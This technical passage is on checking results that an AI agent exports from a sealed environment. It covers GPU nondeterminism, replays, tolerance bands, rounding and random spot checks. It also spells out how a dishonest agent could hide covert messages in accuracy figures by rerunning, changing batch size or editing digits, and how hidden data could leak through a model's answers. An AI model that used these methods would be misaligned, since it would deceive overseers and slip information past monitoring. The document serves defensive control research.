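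Many predictions can change without affecting accuracy much. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks that differed only because of variation in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network kernels. Any two disagreed on about 1,050 of the 10,000 test images. If each disagreement were equally likely to help either network, most would cancel out and leave a typical difference of about 32 images, or 0.3 percentage points, which is close to what they observed.

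Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, made a similar comparison with five runs per setting. On CPUs, runs with the same starting weights and data order gave identical predictions, but on GPUs their weights diverged within 100 steps. The table lists these measurements alongside those for language models.

| Quantity compared | Same seed on GPUs | Different seeds |
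|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy (Summers and Dinneen) | 0.22 points | 0.26 points |
| Test images on which two models disagree (Summers and Dinneen) | 10.5% | 10.7% |
| Test images on which two models disagree (Bhojanapalli and colleagues) | 3.7% | about 8% |
| Relative distance between final weights (*Identically Trained Language Models*) | 1.32 | 1.42 |

Fixing the seed therefore roughly halved the disagreement in one image experiment but hardly changed it in the other. The two studies used different networks and training schedules, so we can't tell from them how much difference a seed makes in general. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020), the standard deviation of accuracy with fixed seeds was 74% of its value with different seeds.

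The spread also depends on which results the agent exports, because a table of results by class can vary much more than a single average. Pham and colleagues' 2020 results, cited in *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026), showed that GPU variation alone could change overall accuracy by up to 2.9% between identical training runs, and accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the outcomes of its own actions, can diverge further because a small change alters the data the program learns from next. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), GPU variation alone produced a standard deviation equal to 12.41% of the average score. With deterministic software, the learning curves of five runs were identical.

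### Repeating a run under the assigned seed

An agent that receives an assigned seed but controls the GPU can run the experiment several times and export the result it prefers. If GPU variation alone gave the ten-minute experiment's results a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the agent could send 4 bits in an average of 16 runs, as it could by choosing the seed. Every log entry would show the assigned seed, and every result would be genuine.

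Even if the variation were reduced to a standard deviation of 0.02 points, or two images, the accuracy figure would still have an entropy of about 3 bits. The reviewer therefore has to count runs, not seeds, when calculating N. If possible, the reviewer should start the experiment and record the first completed result, so that the agent never sees an alternative.

The agent may be able to choose between different images from the same assigned seed by changing the batch size, rather than relying on chance. If it can use any batch size from 1 to 64, and each gives a different image, the choice could carry 6 bits. Conde and colleagues found that repeating the same batch reproduces the same image, so a rerun would confirm whichever version the agent picked.

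To prevent this, the frozen configuration has to include everything that affects the arithmetic. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens et al., 2026) describes a commercial system that fixes the GPU type, driver and library versions, software container, text-generation rules and seed before a model runs, and uses batch-invariant kernels. Some inputs are easy to overlook. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's standard prompt included the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the date change alone made up to 37.6% of the outputs differ, which they could easily have mistaken for a hardware effect.

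Deterministic software prevents the agent from getting a new result by repeating the run, but it takes more computing time. Summers and Dinneen report an increase of around 15% for their image classifier. LMSYS and its partners achieved identical learning curves in two reinforcement-learning runs of a language model, which required deterministic settings in the attention kernel, the matrix library, the training software and the communication between GPUs. Small experiments can also run on CPUs, but Alves and colleagues estimate that deterministic execution is 10 to 100 times slower on CPUs than on GPUs.

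### When an honest result fails to match

GPU variation also makes it harder for an honest agent to prove that it used the assigned seed. Suppose the agent reports 94.07% accuracy, and the reviewer repeats the ten-minute experiment with the same configuration and seed. If the standard deviation between same-seed runs is 0.2 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.28 points, or 28 images. The chance that both runs classify the same number of images correctly is about 1 in 71.

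A reviewer who required reruns to match exactly would reject nearly every honest result. But accepting small differences as hardware noise lets a dishonest agent hide small changes to its results. It could run the experiment once, get 94.05%, report 94.07% to encode its message, and blame the GPU when the rerun doesn't match.

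## Checking a run by repeating it

An assigned seed constrains an agent only if someone checks that the reported result came from it. The most direct check is a replay, in which a trusted machine repeats the run with the frozen configuration and the assigned seed. GPU nondeterminism can make the two results differ slightly, so the reviewer must choose whether to require an exact match, accept small differences, round the figure before exporting it, or export the trusted machine's figure instead of the agent's.

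The table compares these options for the ten-minute experiment, assuming that GPU variation between runs with the same seed is small, with a standard deviation of 0.02 points, or two images.

| What the reviewer does | Most bits left in one accuracy figure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Requires an exact match | 0 | A second run, and a setup that makes runs exactly repeatable |
| Accepts a difference of up to 0.05 points | 3.5 | A second run |
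| Accepts the same difference, then rounds to the nearest 0.5 points | 1, but usually 0 | A second run, and less detail for readers |
| Exports the trusted machine's figure | 0 | A second run |

The zeros depend on the agent being unable to change the configuration after learning the seed. Replaying a run doesn't remove a message that the agent put into the experiment's design.

### Requiring an exact match

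If runs are exactly repeatable, the agent gains nothing by rerunning the experiment, and a replay reveals any digit the agent changes. The reviewer only has to compare two numbers or two hashes.

Alves and colleagues report that this works for language-model inference in their EigenAI system. Two machines with H100 GPUs answered 1,000 prompts repeatedly, and the researchers hashed each prompt together with the model's raw scores and its answer. The hashes matched in all 10,000 runs. None matched between an H100 and an older A100. The repeatable kernels kept 95–98% of the speed of NVIDIA's standard library. These are the developers' own measurements. Faulty memory also caused mismatches until they turned on error correction, so an honest agent can fail an exact comparison even when the software is deterministic.

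The trusted machine therefore needs the same type of GPU as the agent. An outside auditor may not have one, and two systems published in 2026 try to remove this requirement.

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) reproduce a GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. They worked out how NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, add and round numbers. To find the order of addition, they chose a group of terms that cancel exactly, then compared the total with the total when those terms were zero. If the two totals match to the last bit, the hardware must add that group before it includes the remaining terms. The A100's generation adds eight products to the running total, then the other eight. The H100's generation adds all 16 products to the running total in one step and keeps one more bit of precision.

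A simulator that follows these rules matched the hardware exactly on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. But it took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, depending on the number format and the GPU it imitated. At 47 seconds each, replaying 100,000 such multiplications would take nearly two months. Badash and colleagues argue that an auditor can tolerate slow software because one replay is enough. Hawkeye doesn't yet cover attention or the convolutions that many image classifiers use, and its developers haven't built it into a complete model.

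Cooper and colleagues instead make different GPUs do the same arithmetic. Their system, ReproFuse, avoids Tensor Cores and uses the GPU's general-purpose units, which follow a published standard for rounding. It sets the order of additions in each sum based only on the sizes of the matrices. In all seven test cases, the output of a linear layer, the type of layer that does most of a language model's arithmetic, was identical on three generations of GPU. An earlier method, LayerCast, also calculates with 32-bit numbers but leaves the order to NVIDIA's library. Its output differed between at least two of the three GPUs in every case.

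ReproFuse completed whole benchmarks 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. But because it avoids Tensor Cores, its matrix multiplications typically took 2.4 times as long as a Tensor Core version when generating text and 5.6 times as long when processing prompts.

ReproFuse doesn't control attention and a few other steps, so complete answers can still differ. In tests of three models on four benchmarks, only one problem produced different text on different GPUs, because two words tied. Without any countermeasure, 31–100% of problems did. The underlying scores matched less often than the text. The gap between the top two words' scores was identical at 98.4% of positions on an A100 and an L40S, but at only 9.6% when one GPU was an H100. A reviewer with mixed hardware could therefore compare the text, but a hash that includes raw scores, like EigenAI's, would usually not match.

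Neither system yet replays a whole training run. For the ten-minute experiment, the practical way to get an exact match is to run deterministic software on two identical GPUs.

### Accepting small differences

If runs aren't exactly repeatable, the reviewer has to allow some difference between the agent's figure and the replay's. If each run varies with a standard deviation of two images, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 images. A tolerance of ±0.05 points, or five images, then accepts about 95% of honest results. The agent can report any of the 11 figures within that tolerance and still pass, so its choice of figure can carry up to log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits.

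The agent can write a message into this band without searching. Suppose its run gives 94.05% and it wants to send 2 bits. If the codebook gives any four neighbouring figures four different labels, the agent can reach the right label by moving its figure by 0.02 points or less. Because it doesn't know exactly what the replay will give, the change raises the risk of rejection, but only from about 5% to 7%. Sending 3 bits raises the risk to about 14%.

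Editing the reported figures is much easier than grinding. Hiding a 2-bit message in each of 20 results would take 80 runs by grinding, but only 20 if the agent edits the figures, and the computing records would show nothing unusual. A reviewer who compared the reported and replayed figures could notice that the differences are slightly too large, but would need about 200 results to distinguish these 2-bit edits from ordinary noise.

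The band also has to widen as GPU variation increases. If runs with the same seed vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, as they did in Summers and Dinneen's experiment, the reviewer needs a band of about ±0.55 points to accept 95% of honest results. That band contains 111 figures and leaves the agent 6.8 bits. A reviewer who repeats nothing and accepts any figure within three standard deviations of the average leaves 6.9 bits, so the replay hardly restricts the agent in this case.

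Badash and colleagues make a similar criticism of systems that treat hardware differences as small enough to ignore. Nobody has shown that ignoring them is safe against an adversary, who might hide harmful changes among the rounding differences.

### Rounding before export

The reviewer can compare the detailed figures in private and export only a rounded one. For example, the reviewer might accept differences of up to 0.05 points and round to the nearest 0.5. If the replay gives 94.07%, the agent can report anything from 94.02% to 94.12%, but all these figures round to 94.0%, which removes the agent's edit.

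If the replay gives 94.23%, however, the accepted figures run from 94.18% to 94.28% and include the rounding boundary at 94.25%. The agent can then choose whether readers see 94.0% or 94.5%, which is one bit. With an average accuracy of 94%, the accepted range includes a rounding boundary for about 18% of seeds. The average leak is therefore at most 0.18 bits per figure, or about 9 bits over 50 figures.

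Rounding works only if the intervals are much wider than the band of accepted differences. If the reviewer rounds to the nearest 0.1 points, each interval contains 10 possible figures and the band contains 11, so the band always crosses a boundary. The agent may then be able to send a bit in every figure it reports.

The reviewer could instead round both figures first and require them to match. This takes away the agent's choice but also rejects honest results near a rounding boundary. With intervals of 0.5 points, about 4% of honest results would fail. Halving the GPU variation would halve that share, but the share would reach zero only if runs matched exactly.

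*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, also proposes rounding during training. According to Badash and colleagues, the method rounds intermediate results so that small differences don't accumulate, and the trainer stores its rounding decisions, which takes a lot of storage. A system meant to stop covert messages would need to handle these records carefully. If a verifier has to accept either rounding direction for a value near a boundary, a dishonest trainer can choose the direction and so influence every later step. It could try several choices and keep the run with the accuracy it wants.

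### Exporting the trusted machine's result

All of these comparisons need a full second run, and once the reviewer has that run, they can export its result and keep the agent's figure inside. The trusted machine's result still contains GPU noise, but the agent didn't choose that noise. The receiver sees the same result even if the agent ran the experiment 16 times or edited the last digit of its own figure, so N is 1 even if GPU variation is as large as the variation between seeds.

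The reviewer has to export the first completed run, whether or not the two figures agree. If the reviewer released the agent's figure whenever it fell within 0.05 points of the replay, the agent would get its 3.5 bits back. A large difference is still worth investigating because it may come from a bug or an invented result.

Repeating a run requires a full second run on hardware that the agent can't control. The second run takes ten minutes for the image classifier, but three weeks for a model that took three weeks to train. A lab can avoid training twice if the agent uses other seeds during development and leaves the final run to the trusted machine, but the agent then has to wait for that run before it can build on the result.

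The trusted machine should always run the quick stages itself, such as bootstrap intervals and plots. If repeating the training takes too much compute, it can take the agent's finished model and repeat only the test. This prevents the agent from inventing an accuracy figure or searching over error bars, but the agent can still train several models and submit the one whose accuracy encodes its message.

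EigenAI replaces results in a similar way, but only after a dispute. A committee of verifiers repeats the calculation, and if they reject the original answer, the answer most of them got replaces it.

### How much can hide in a language model's answers

A company that serves a language model to many users may not want to repeat every answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* still uses a tolerance but measures how much information could be hidden within it. In the paper's scenario, an attacker controls the server and hides the model's weights in the answers. A trusted log records each prompt, answer and seed, and a separate machine checks a random sample.

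The check has four steps:

1. The verifier feeds the prompt and the logged answer through the model in one pass. This gives the probability of every possible token at each position, and typically processes tokens 3 to 10 times as fast as generating them.
2. It uses the seed to recreate the random numbers behind the answer. In the sampling method that the paper tested, the server adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total.
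3. It estimates how likely rounding noise is to have made the logged token win. If this is very unlikely, the token fails.
4. It counts the tokens that would have passed at each position. The logarithm of that count is the most information the attacker could hide there, and adding up the positions gives a limit for the whole answer.

The single pass is faster, and it also means that a harmless difference affects only one position, because the verifier evaluates each token given the preceding text in the log. If the verifier generated its own answer, one different token could change everything after it.

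Rounding noise rarely gives the attacker a choice of token. In the paper's experiments, noise left the next token undetermined at only about 2% of positions. In a separate test, the researchers sent one prompt 1,000 times with the same seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini and drew all the answers as a tree. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one continuation. For a Llama model on the researchers' own machine, the share was 99.8%.

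For the largest model, the scoring method wrongly gave the worst possible score to about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens. The researchers therefore added a second test based on how highly the model ranked the token. With a cutoff of eight, a low-scoring token counts as suspicious if it is among the model's eight highest-ranked tokens, and it can carry at most 3 bits of information. A low-scoring token ranked below the top eight counts as dangerous and could carry as much information as a free choice from the whole vocabulary.

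The researchers tested four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that the verifier reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%. An attacker who could otherwise steal a one-terabyte model in about a day would need more than 200 days.

The paper gives two different false-positive rates for this result: below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract, but 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the list of contributions. The difference matters in practice because the rate applies to individual tokens. If errors were independent, a 1% rate would cause at least one false alarm in 99% of honest 500-token answers, while a 0.01% rate would cause one or more in about 5%. Anyone planning to use the method should measure the rate on their own system.

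The 0.5% limit is also less reassuring for short messages than for model weights. The paper puts a free choice from the vocabulary at about 16 bits per token, and 0.5% of that is 0.08 bits. A 500-token answer could then carry up to 40 bits, enough to pick one item from a trillion. This is a worst-case limit, and the researchers expect real attacks to achieve much less. They also suggest lowering the limit by having the server choose among equally plausible tokens by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. Like rounding, this would turn several acceptable outputs into one.

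The limit holds only if the attacker can't choose seeds and has a bounded number of retries. An attacker who could choose the seed would keep trying new ones until the model's unaltered answer carried the message. Every token would then pass the check, because the model did produce that answer from the logged seed.

The paper suggests that a provider could hold back each answer until it passes the check, and generate a new one if it fails. If the suspect server generates the replacement, that is another attempt and should count towards N. If the trusted machine generates it, the user receives the trusted machine's own output.

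### Why the limit doesn't carry over to training

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* covers only text generation. Its counting argument also works for a trained model's accuracy, where the acceptable outputs are figures instead of tokens. But training lacks the features that keep the number of acceptable outputs so small for text.

Text consists of separate tokens, and a tiny rounding difference usually doesn't change which token is chosen. But a training step updates every weight, and rounding differences directly affect the new values, so most weights can differ after a single step. If a verifier ignored just the last bit of each weight, it would leave a million bits unchecked at every step for a model with a million weights.

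The verifier could still imitate the single pass by repeating short sections of the training from saved copies of the weights. Each section would start from the agent's own weights, so differences wouldn't accumulate during the check. But the verifier would have to accept weights that match within some tolerance, and the agent could exploit that tolerance without ever exporting the weights. Because a one-bit change to a single weight can alter the final accuracy about as much as a new seed, an agent could make a different one-bit change in each of 16 runs and export the accuracy that encodes its message. Every section of the chosen run would pass, since the change is smaller than the tolerance.

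Checking sections in this way can show that the agent did roughly the right training, but it doesn't limit how many times the agent ran that training. For training, the reviewer has to rely on exact repeatability, the trusted machine's own result, or the weaker limit from the number of final figures they would accept. The method in the paper applies when the experiment tests a finished language model, because the model's answers are ordinary generated text.

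### Random spot checks

Replaying every result doubles the computing bill, so a reviewer may prefer to replay a random share. If they check each result with probability s, and the agent has falsified m of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^m.

This assumes that a replay always exposes a falsified result, which is true when the comparison is exact. If the comparison allows a tolerance, small edits would pass even if the reviewer checked them.

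| Share replayed | 1 falsified result | 8 falsified results | 32 falsified results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 10% | 10% | 57% | 97% |
| 25% | 25% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

Spot checks are efficient when an attacker has to cheat often. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* calculates that if 1% of answers contain hidden data, checking 460 random answers gives a 99% chance of finding at least one that does. If the verifier needs 100 examples before it can recognise an attack, it has to check 12,460 answers for the same chance. These numbers barely depend on the total number of answers, so a service that produces a million answers a day could check only a tiny fraction of them.

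A research project that exports 50 figures is different, because an agent may need to falsify only one. The chance of detection then equals the share of figures that the reviewer replays, so a 99% chance requires replaying practically all of them. Spot checks are also less likely to catch a message concentrated in one result. With 10% of results checked, an agent that spreads 32 bits over eight invented figures has a 57% chance of being caught. If it puts all 32 bits into one invented table, the chance is 10%.

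The agent must not be able to predict which results the reviewer will check, or it will cheat only in the others. The reviewer can record all the results first and then choose which to check with dice or a beacon value. The reviewer should also hold back the whole batch until the replays are finished, because a hidden message can't be taken back once the results are published.

Where results go out before anyone checks them, spot checks can only deter. Alves and colleagues describe the incentive with a simple formula. If cheating brings a gain G, detection brings a penalty S, and the chance of detection is π, the expected gain is

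(1 − π)G − πS.

With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty must be more than nine times the gain to deter cheating. EigenAI's operators put down a deposit that they lose if a formal challenge succeeds. An AI agent in a sealed environment has no deposit, and losing its right to export results may not matter if it needs to send only one message. For a single important figure, the reviewer should therefore do a full replay.
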